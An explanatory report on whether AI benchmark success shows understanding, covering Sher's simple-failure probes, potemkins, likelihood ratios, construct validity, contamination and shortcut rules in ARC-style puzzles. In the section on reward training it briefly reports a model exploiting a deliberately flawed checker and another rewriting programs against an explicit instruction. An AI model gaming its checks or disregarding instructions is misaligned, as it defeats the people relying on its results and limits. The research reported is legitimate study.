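# Can hard tests show that an AI system understands a domain?

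## What is the question, and what would count as understanding?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Researchers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of the questions come from exams that people take, such as mathematics competitions and medical licensing exams. People normally credit a student who solves the hard problems in a subject with understanding it, but researchers disagree about whether a model that gives the same answers deserves the same credit. This matters in practice because anyone who relies on a model for unfamiliar work needs to know whether its answers will still be good when the questions change.

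In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the psychologist Shlomi Sher argued in his essay *On Artifice and Intelligence* that it is unsafe to infer understanding from a system's success on hard problems. He reasoned that training a system to reproduce human writing pushes it to produce what a person who understood would have written, by whatever means work. The system may do this by understanding, or it may do human-like things in ways no human would. Since a good imitation would include solutions to hard problems, solving one does not settle which has happened. Sher therefore looked for the simplest questions that a system gets wrong.

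A result favours understanding to the degree that P(result | the system understands) exceeds P(result | it works some other way). If a system that works some other way could also solve a hard problem, the two probabilities are close and success is only weak evidence of understanding. A mistake that nobody with a grasp of the subject would make is much more likely if the system works some other way. Both probabilities can be disputed, and most of the argument over Sher's method is about one or the other.

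In one of Sher's examples, two people called Jack and Jill sit beside each other. Whoever is next to Jack is angry and whoever is next to Jill is happy, and the question is which of the two is happy. Jack is the one next to Jill, so the answer is Jack, which is easy to see if you picture the two of them. In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 answered Jill. That result from one model doesn't show what the systems of 2026 get wrong. Sher also gave four rules for building such questions, and he worried that later models would simply learn the ones he published.

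In this report, a *difficulty-based test* is a test made up of problems chosen because most people, or most experts, find them hard. A *simple-failure probe* is an easy question asked to find out whether a system makes a mistake that a person who understands the subject would not.

### How a language model is trained

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software cuts a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole collection. Learning any regularity that helps with prediction lowers that sum, whether the regularity is a fact about the world or a habit of phrasing.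 Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text at more than ten trillion tokens. The model produced by this stage is called a base model.

Next, people compare the model's replies and say which they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers use those preferences to build a reward model, a second program that scores replies, and then train the language model to produce replies that score well. This is called reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries things and the procedure makes the rewarded ones more frequent.

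In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a checker instead of a person. The checker gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied such a reward directly to a base model. They used no human worked solutions at that stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. Its average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so for the released version the team added conversational examples and a further round of training on human preferences.

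Developers now combine all of this. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 on data including public internet text and material from partners, users and human trainers, and that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, likewise credits both pre-training (the prediction stage) and reinforcement learning.

### Is it still imitation?

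"Imitation" fairly describes the prediction stage. Whether it still describes a model after the later stages depends partly on what rewarding correct answers adds, and researchers disagree about that.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions of the same models after training on checkable answers. They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the trained versions solved more problems. With many attempts, the base models overtook them, by about 9% at 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark. To check for lucky guesses, the team read the working behind the rarest successes on a set of school problems. For 24 of 25 of these problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. They concluded that the reward makes a model more reliable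 at finding solutions it could already find. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, saw much the same pattern across 14 pairs of models on tasks that need several steps of tool use. On a simulated shopping site, one base model solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, against 56% for its trained counterpart.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives good evidence on the other side. The researchers built a toy language in which they knew every rule and could check every step. The model had to shrink a long string of letters back to a single letter, and on the harder problems it did not have enough space to work through the string one rule at a time. Given 1,024 attempts, the base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels. After training on final answers alone, the model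 reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, because it had found valid shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a". The model learned to make and reuse such jumps, though its earlier training had contained only the single rules.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Reward training can only strengthen successes that the model happens to produce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a common training method compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. In their experiments, reward training alone left the range of solvable problems about the same, while a few worked solutions from a teacher, followed by reward training, widened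 it by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the state of the base model, and found that even a model with every component skill could fail to learn the combination if it never sampled a complete solution. Most of this work used models of modest size, up to about 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it would be rash to infer a limit for the largest commercial systems from it.

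For Sher's argument, though, the dispute matters less than one might expect. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out that rewarding correct answers defines success but leaves the method open. They trained models to repair faulty programs that people had fixed with small changes. A model trained on the human fixes also made small changes, but they were often wrong. A model trained on test results fixed more programs but rewrote them from scratch, despite an explicit instruction not to. Reward training therefore weakens the charge that a model only copies, but it also makes the model somewhat less likely to use human methods. It selects methods that work, which counts in the model's favour, but only as reliably as the checker identifies correct answers. When Damani and colleagues used a deliberately flawed checker, ordinary reward training taught the model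 to exploit the flaw.

### What the two kinds of test look like

Humanity's Last Exam is a pure example of a test based on difficulty. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025. They collected questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects and kept only those that leading models of the time had failed. One question is how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports, which few people outside the field could even begin to work out. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a similar test for mathematics. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and a specialist may need hours or days to solve one. The answers are objects such as large whole numbers, which a program can check and a guess will almost never match.

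The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, takes the other direction. The computer scientist François Chollet published it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and one hidden rule turns every input into its output. The solver works out the rule, receives a new input grid, and has to produce the output cell by cell, including its height and width. In one puzzle the inputs contain green lines on a black background, and in the outputs every area that the lines fully enclose has turned yellow. Most people see this at a glance. The puzzles call for no schooling beyond everyday notions such as object, inside, count and symmetry, and since each has its own rule, a solver cannot get far by recalling an earlier one. (ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 edition, replaces the pairs of grids with small interactive games.)

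ARC closely resembles the Jack and Jill question, with two differences. Some ARC puzzles take a person several minutes, and the result is usually a percentage over many puzzles, whereas Sher cared about a single telling mistake.

### Three accounts of understanding

What any of these tests could show depends on what understanding is, and there is no agreement on that.

On one account, understanding is a reliable ability. Someone understands fractions if she can add them, notice a wrong sum, halve a recipe and explain to a child why a third is more than a quarter. Enough varied behaviour of this kind is then evidence of understanding. Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, that a machine should count as thinking if a judge in conversation cannot tell it from a person, roughly fits this account. Its weakness is that the judge can be fooled. *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, a December 2021 column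 in Quanta Magazine, recalls that a very simple chatbot of the 1960s persuaded people that it understood them. Stricter versions of the account also require stability. Erik Arakelyan, a researcher interviewed by Ananya in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, expects a model that understands a sentence to draw the same conclusions when the sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.

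On another account, understanding requires a structured internal model. A system understands the Jack and Jill question if it represents two people in two places and reads the answer off that arrangement. Right answers are at best indirect evidence of this, and how the system reached them is better evidence. Ananya describes researchers who checked the steps of long multiplications by models of the GPT-4 period and found right final answers with wrong intermediate steps. The Quanta column holds a demanding version of this account. It argues that following a sentence about a sports car passing a mail truck requires knowing what vehicles are and how they move, and that a machine exposed only to language cannot know that. The premise that models are exposed only to language is now dated, since Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists more than a billion images alongside the text, but it remains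 an open question whether images supply the knowledge the column found missing.

According to a last group of accounts, no behaviour could be enough for understanding. In his Chinese Room thought experiment (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook so good that readers outside the room take him for a native speaker. Searle held that the man understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position.

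If Searle is right, neither Humanity's Last Exam nor the Jack and Jill question can show that a system understands. The dispute between hard tests and simple failures therefore matters only on the other two accounts, and the working definition draws on both. In this report, *understanding a domain* means grasping its concepts well enough to give correct and mutually consistent answers across their many uses, familiar or not. This is closest to the ability account, but the consistency requirement comes from the internal-model account, because answers drawn from a single internal model should agree with each other. The definition also allows for degrees, and a system may meet it for arithmetic but not for seating arrangements.

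### From a score to an ability

Psychologists and linguists distinguish *performance*, which here means a system's test score, from *competence*, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. A person can fail an exam despite knowing the material, because of a misprint, or pass without knowing it, by using a stolen answer key. A language model's score can also misrepresent its competence for reasons that someone used to testing people would be unlikely to consider. Ananya reports a study of 11 models in which changing the order of the multiple-choice options could affect their scores, although the order has nothing to do with knowledge of the subject.

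*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, which deals with things that cannot be observed directly, such as personality traits. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by separating the phenomenon, the task and the metric. In one well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A score supports a claim about the phenomenon only to the extent that the task represents the phenomenon and the metric captures success at the task.

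Many benchmark papers don't justify those links. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Among the articles that defined the phenomenon they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. Researchers nonetheless tend to report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Bean and colleagues give the example that some benchmarks reuse problems from a competition that forbids calculators. Those problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them would poorly predict how it does with larger numbers.

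## Why does a hard exam work for people, and when does it carry over to a machine?

An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, yet a good mark convinces most teachers that the pupil understands the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works for people because they misunderstand things in only a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven) will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two is enough to reveal the mistake. The same exam works on a language model only if its misunderstandings are similarly few and regular.

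The Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that physics teachers use for basic Newtonian mechanics, relies on this openly. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) describes how Halloun and Hestenes collected the common-sense ideas that conflict with Newton's. One of these is that the larger of two objects exerts the greater force. A student who believes this will answer that a truck pushes harder on a car than the car pushes back, when the two forces are equal. According to *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015), the wrong options in such tests often come from years of research on what students get wrong. A student who avoids all of them has probably avoided most of the mistakes that students make.

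### Keystone sets and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues express the idea mathematically. X is the set of all texts that bear on a concept, such as proposed definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each text in X the value 1 (a valid use of the concept) or 0 (an invalid one). The correct interpretation is f∗. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, so it contains f∗ and all the human misunderstandings.

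A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly understands the concept. In symbols, S is a keystone set if every f in Fₕ that satisfies f(x) = f∗(x) for all x in S is equal to f∗, and no question can be removed from S without losing this property.

Let Fₗ be the set of interpretations that any possible language model could have. A model might answer the whole keystone set correctly and still have an interpretation other than f∗. Mancoridis and colleagues call each question such a model gets wrong a *potemkin*, after the façades known as Potemkin villages. Their central result is that a keystone set is a valid test for language models if Fₗ = Fₕ, meaning that models can interpret the concept in exactly the ways people can.

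### An example with prime numbers

A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. Suppose that people misunderstand primes in just two ways. Some count every odd number above 1 as prime but get the even numbers right. Others count 1 as prime and get everything else right. The questions "Is 9 prime?" and "Is 1 prime?" then form a keystone set. Each question exposes a different misunderstanding, so both are needed.

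We can now add a machine that has memorised which numbers up to 100 are prime. It classifies any larger number as prime if the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9.

| | Is 1 prime? | Is 9 prime? | Is 121 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | no | no |
| Person who counts odd numbers above 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Person who counts 1 | yes | no | no |
| Machine | no | no | yes |

The machine passes the exam but then calls 121 prime. Because 121 is 11 × 11, it is a potemkin. Outside the exam, the machine gives the right answer for about 76% of the numbers between 101 and 1,000. It never misses a prime in that range, because every prime there ends in one of the four digits, but 217 of the 360 numbers it calls prime are composite.

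Adding "Is 121 prime?" to the exam would reveal this machine's misunderstanding, but not that of a machine that had memorised the answers for numbers up to 1,000. For any finite list of questions, some function agrees with f∗ on the whole list but disagrees with it elsewhere, so no exam can rule out every conceivable misunderstanding, in people or machines. To infer understanding from an exam result, we must also assume something about which misunderstandings actually occur. For people, long experience of teaching supports that assumption.

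A pass still predicts how a model will do on similar questions. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. The machine above would get a perfect score on any exam that took its numbers from 1 to 100, but it would start to fail when a user asked about larger numbers.

### Do machines have to err exactly as people do?

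Mancoridis and colleagues state their result for Fₗ = Fₕ, but it also holds if Fₗ is only contained in Fₕ, meaning that models can have some human misunderstandings and no others. A model's interpretation f is in Fₗ, and therefore in Fₕ. If the model answers all of S correctly, then f = f∗ by the definition of a keystone set.

The exam can work for a machine even when Fₗ is not contained in Fₕ. Suppose a machine applies the last-digit rule to every number, including the small ones. No person in the example makes this mistake, so it is in Fₗ but not in Fₕ, yet the machine calls 9 prime and fails. The exam works as long as no wrong interpretation in Fₗ would pass it. If Fₗ equals Fₕ, the only added benefit is that the exam has no unnecessary questions. If machines never counted 1 as prime, "Is 1 prime?" would be unnecessary for them but harmless.

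Taken literally, the condition is almost certain to fail, because Fₗ covers any possible language model, and someone could train one on the last-digit rule. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a single model with potemkins is enough to show that keystone sets are invalid tests for language models. In their experiments, models that had defined a concept correctly often failed to use it. Such models defeat the guarantee, but a pass can still be evidence of understanding, because a test that some systems pass without understanding may still be right about most systems.

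The framework also sets a stricter standard for understanding than ordinary exams do. A person who knows what a prime is may say in a hurry that 91 is one (it is 7 × 13), and her answers then don't match f∗. Teachers allow for such slips. *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* puts the usual threshold for a Newtonian understanding at around 60% correct. Once slips are possible, a pass or a failure is only evidence of whether someone understands, not proof.

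Models seem to share a good many human misunderstandings, as one would expect of systems trained on human writing. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested models from two families on 3,202 multiple-choice questions for which they had records of students' answers. Each question had three wrong options, so a model that erred at random would pick the students' most common wrong answer about a third of the time. When the models erred, they picked it in roughly 49% to 59% of cases. This kind of study can't reveal much about misunderstandings that people don't share, because the models could choose only among wrong answers that the question writers had supplied, and those are unlikely to include a mistake that no student would make.

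### How much is a pass worth?

Since the guarantee fails so easily, it is more useful to ask how far a result should change one's mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds of understanding after a pass = odds before × P(pass | understands) / P(pass | does not understand)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. The numbers here are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 90% of people who understand a subject pass its hard exam, and 1% of those who don't understand it pass anyway. A pass then multiplies the odds of understanding by 90. If you started at even odds, you should now be about 99% sure that the person understands the subject.

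Suppose machines take the same exam, and 60% of those that don't understand the domain can pass it in some other way. The same passing mark now multiplies the odds that a machine understands the domain by only 1.5. If the odds were even before the exam, a pass raises the probability of understanding to 60%.

A failure works the same way, using the probabilities of failing instead of passing. With these numbers, failing the hard exam divides a person's odds of understanding by about 10 and a machine's by 4.

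Simple-failure probes, such as the question about Jack and Jill, are different because a wrong answer is much stronger evidence than a correct one. Suppose that 99% of systems that understand the concept answer an easy question correctly, as do 80% of those that don't. A correct answer then raises the odds that a system understands the concept by a factor of only 1.24, while a wrong answer divides those odds by 20.

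| Test (illustrative numbers) | Pass rate with understanding | Pass rate without | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam, person | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9.9 |
| Hard exam, machine | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 4 |
| Easy question, machine | 99% | 80% | 1.24 | 20 |

The imbalance arises because a pass can raise the odds of understanding only so far. If 80% of machines without understanding pass, a pass can multiply those odds by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, even if every machine with understanding passes. A failure has no such limit, and it counts for more the more rarely systems that understand fail. This is the simplest argument for Sher's method, but it also shows a weakness. If systems that understand the concept got the easy question wrong 10% of the time instead of 1%, perhaps because the wording confused them, a wrong answer would only halve the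 odds. Most easy questions also reveal little, because even a machine without understanding usually gets them right, so the tester has to find one that it gets wrong.

Asking more questions can help make up for a weak hard exam when the new questions would defeat a method that could have produced the earlier answers. If each pass independently multiplied the odds that a machine understands the domain by 1.5, ten passes would multiply them by about 58. But the passes are unlikely to be independent, because whatever got a machine through one question will often get it through the next. The machine that memorised which numbers up to 100 are prime would answer fifty questions in that range as easily as one, so the other forty-nine would not help distinguish it from a machine that understands primes.

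Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a related argument based on the psychologist Paul Meehl's idea that a good test puts a theory in "grave danger" of failing. Their example is the claim that a language model has a human-like personality because its average scores on a personality test are close to human averages. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages lie near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. The tests also include statements that point in opposite directions, some of which are scored in reverse. A model that answers 4 to everything gets a 4 for agreeing that it is talkative and a 2 for agreeing that it is quiet, which averages to 3. Matching the human average is hardly evidence of a personality, because a model without one could easily do it.

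Sühr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an imaginary benchmark, "IntelliBench", whose questions are hard even for experts. Its makers say it measures general intelligence, on the grounds that models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. The researchers reply that all of the benchmarks might be tracking something else, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

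### Does the test measure the same thing in both?

Psychologists face a version of this problem when they use a test designed for one group on another. A test has *measurement invariance* if equally able test-takers have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, P(X | ξ, g) = P(X | ξ), where X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability and g for the group. A mathematics test full of long word problems would probably lack measurement invariance between native speakers and people still learning the language, because two pupils who are equally good at mathematics would get different scores if one read more slowly.

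The prime-number exam lacks measurement invariance between the people and the machine in the example, because a machine that misunderstands primes passes it while a person who misunderstands them fails. Comparisons of scores depend on measurement invariance. When developers compare a model's results on a university entrance exam with the distribution of human results, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, they invite readers to conclude that the model has the ability of a person with that score. Sühr and colleagues say this conclusion is unjustified without first testing for invariance.

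To test for it, researchers fit a statistical model of how each answer depends on the ability. The simplest version is Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ, where Xᵢ is the score on question i, αᵢ is a baseline, λᵢ is how strongly the answer reflects the ability ξ, and εᵢ is random error. The researchers estimate these quantities separately for each group. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the test works differently in the two groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) applied this approach to language models, and the results for personality tests have been poor. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises one study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers lacked the five-part structure of human answers. In *Do Psychometric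 Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and high scores sometimes went with less of the behaviour they should have predicted.

These are tests of attitudes and character, so they are only indirect evidence about exams. A model can describe itself falsely, but 121 is either prime or not. There is more direct evidence from Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, who used school and language exams. For some of these exams, the examiners had already worked out how the chance of a correct answer rises with a person's ability. The standard formula is

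P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker candidates, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. If the exams worked in the same way for models, the same a, b and c would predict their answers. Säuberli and colleagues calculated what an average student should do on each question and compared this with the probabilities that 18 models gave to the correct answers. The predictions matched the results of real students almost perfectly, with correlations close to 1. For the models the correlations were mostly low. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds they were negative, so that certain models were more confident on the questions that children found harder. The researchers had even adjusted the models' confidence to resemble that of the students,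 using the same data, which should have flattered the models.

The models in that study were fairly small by today's standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, but the mismatch has appeared elsewhere too. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites work on a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, in which ten models consistently made the questions look easier than they were for people. These results undermine the practice of reading a model's exam score as though a student had earned it, but they don't show that the models failed to understand the material. A system could understand history and still have trouble with different questions than students do.

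Measurement invariance is also hard to apply to machines because it is a relation between groups, and it is unclear what the group of machines is. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, and that researchers disagree about whether to treat a model as an individual or a population. And a benchmark may not work the same way for every model. The popular benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law would raise a model's overall score without making it more intelligent in general.

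Sühr and colleagues see a use for benchmarks in ranking models, and they discuss computer scientist Moritz Hardt's defence of this use. When researchers rebuilt two image benchmarks, the models' scores changed but their order stayed much the same. However, such rankings are reliable only among models trained on the same data, a condition that people and language models don't meet.

### Attempts to measure construct validity

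If a test designed for people can't be taken on trust, researchers can still check whether the scores of many models fit the pattern expected of real abilities. Scores on two tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (*convergent validity*), and more closely than scores on tests of different abilities (*discriminant validity*). If models' mathematics scores correlated as strongly with their geography scores as with their scores on another mathematics test, there would be little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

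*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from Oxford, looked for such patterns in the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, which ranged from counting objects to recognising sarcasm. It used factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many scores by a few hidden quantities, or factors. The standard version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and correlated with the models' number of parameters. The thesis concludes that this factor is mainly a stand-in for size, which has no counterpart in people, and that earlier researchers were wrong to treat a similar factor as a general ability. That conclusion may be premature, since size accounted for only about 47% of the variation in the factor, and larger models might do better because they really are more able.

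The thesis proposes an alternative method that treats a model's size as a cause of its ability and lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve. This method replaces the dominant factor with three substantial ones, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One of them appears mostly in the largest models and concerns tasks with many steps, such as keeping track of objects as people swap them. However, including size may have contributed little to this improvement, because a version with the curve but without size produced almost the same three factors. The new method also predicted scores on new tasks with a smaller average error than a rival method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence is also limited to multiple-choice questions.

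Even a clean result of this kind would not show understanding. Factor analysis can show that several tasks draw on something in common, but that could be a trick that works on all of them. To tell understanding from such a trick, you need a theory of what else a system that understands should be able to do. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends setting out such a theory as a *nomological network*, a set of predictions about how one ability relates to others and to behaviour. Meehl and Lee Cronbach introduced the term in 1955. The paper argues that such a network gives a word like "reasoning" a definite meaning for language models without settling whether reasoning exists inside them. For primes, the network might include the prediction that a model that can identify them can also factor other numbers. The machine with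 the memorised list might do well on the exam, but it would have no way to factor 121 into 11 × 11.

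## How else could a machine pass a hard test, and what rules that out?

The machine that memorised the primes up to 100 is imaginary, but real systems can also pass tests without understanding the domain. The more ways a test allows them to do this, the weaker a pass is as evidence of understanding. Test designers can rule out many of these ways, but each needs its own precaution. For example, keeping the questions secret stops a model from recalling the answers, but not from making a thousand attempts until one works.

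### Memorised answers

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a system's training data. To measure its effect, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on ordinary text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Ten copies made little difference to the scores, but about 100 copies raised them almost to the maximum. The researchers then either reworded the problems without changing the numbers, or changed the numbers and kept the wording. In both cases the scores fell to practically zero, the same level as models that had never seen the test.

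Models of this size can't do competition mathematics, so the experiment shows what pure recall looks like, but not how much of a large model's score comes from it. Recall also proved fragile, since one wrong token can be enough to make a model lose track of a memorised solution. The software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

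Larger models can also benefit from training examples that are not exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*. These are training examples that are worded differently from a test question but would teach a model how to solve it. For example, one test question was to write a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written program that does the same thing.

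The team searched about 260 gigabytes of text, comprising 1% of the data from the prediction stage and all the data from the later stages. Software retrieved the training examples closest in content to each test question, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. It found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. The model judged so many candidates for each problem that even rare mistakes could have inflated these figures, so the team had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. The 99% of the prediction data that the team didn't search probably contains more duplicates. Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, but their filters mostly detect matching strings of characters or words. None of the methods the team tried removed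 more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half left out of the extra training. The team estimated that duplicates make up about 4 in 10,000 examples in real training data. When the extra training included duplicates at that rate, accuracy on the left-out questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that resembled the questions but weren't duplicates barely helped. Scores on related tests mostly stayed the same, but the related test for MuSR was a weak comparison because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it before the extra training.

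If these results hold for larger models, writing new questions only partly solves the problem, because a model that has practised one kind of question may find new questions of that kind easy too. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of school word problems. A model that has seen three of them may have to reason through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern. A good test therefore needs new kinds of questions as well as new wording.

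The developers of most commercial models keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the models' answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions from MMLU with one wrong option hidden and asked for the missing text. Someone who knows the subject still wouldn't know the exact wording of a wrong option, but the models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time on average. This is suggestive at best, because some wrong options are easy to guess. One capable model also scored only 29% on the ordinary questions, where guessing would give 25%, so something may have been wrong with the set-up.

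The best protection is to write new questions and keep them private, as Epoch AI does with nearly all of FrontierMath. But OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, and Epoch withheld the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro, the model should have done better on the 28, but it solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld ones. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that the access raised the score.

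### Shortcuts

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse named Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who did not know the answer and with questioners he could not see, and Hans failed both tests. Questioners who knew the answer tensed slightly while Hans tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, and he had learned to stop when they relaxed. Harder sums would not have revealed this, because Hans was responding to the questioner instead of calculating.

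Hans was using a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on the test but isn't the one the test was meant to elicit. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for shortcuts in the answers of three models from 2025. They used ConceptARC, an easier relative of ARC with 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. For each puzzle, they asked the models for the rule as well as the output grid. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

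The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour, while people saw pictures. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, and people solved 73.0%. When the researchers also let o3 run Python code, it solved 75.6%. They examined the rules from that run and found that about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people.

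In one puzzle the input is a row of colours, coded as numbers, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got it right with a rule that returns the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often, wherever they are in the row. This works for 2, 5, 7, where each number appears once and the second smallest, 5, is in the middle. If you swap the first two cells to get 5, 2, 7, the middle is now 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. The numbers were arbitrary labels for the colours, so their size should not have mattered.

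The gap between o3 and people may be smaller than it looks. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule they gave was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these rules had been unintended, the human share would have been about 26%, close to o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 7%. People might also have taken numerical shortcuts if they had seen tables of numbers, which nobody has tested. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 of the puzzles, only a little over half of the rules fell into the same category every time, so the 27% describes a tendency more than a fixed way of solving puzzles.

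The score overstated the models' grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were given as numbers but understated it when they were given as images. With images and Python, o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the correct grid for 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which made the answer wrong even when they had found the right idea.

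A designer can rule out a particular shortcut by including questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A row such as 5, 2, 7 among the examples would have made Claude's rule fail, and shuffling the colour codes from one example to the next would defeat most rules of this sort. But the designer has to think of the shortcut first, and someone writing a puzzle about the middle of a row is unlikely to think of a rule that picks the second smallest of the rarest numbers.

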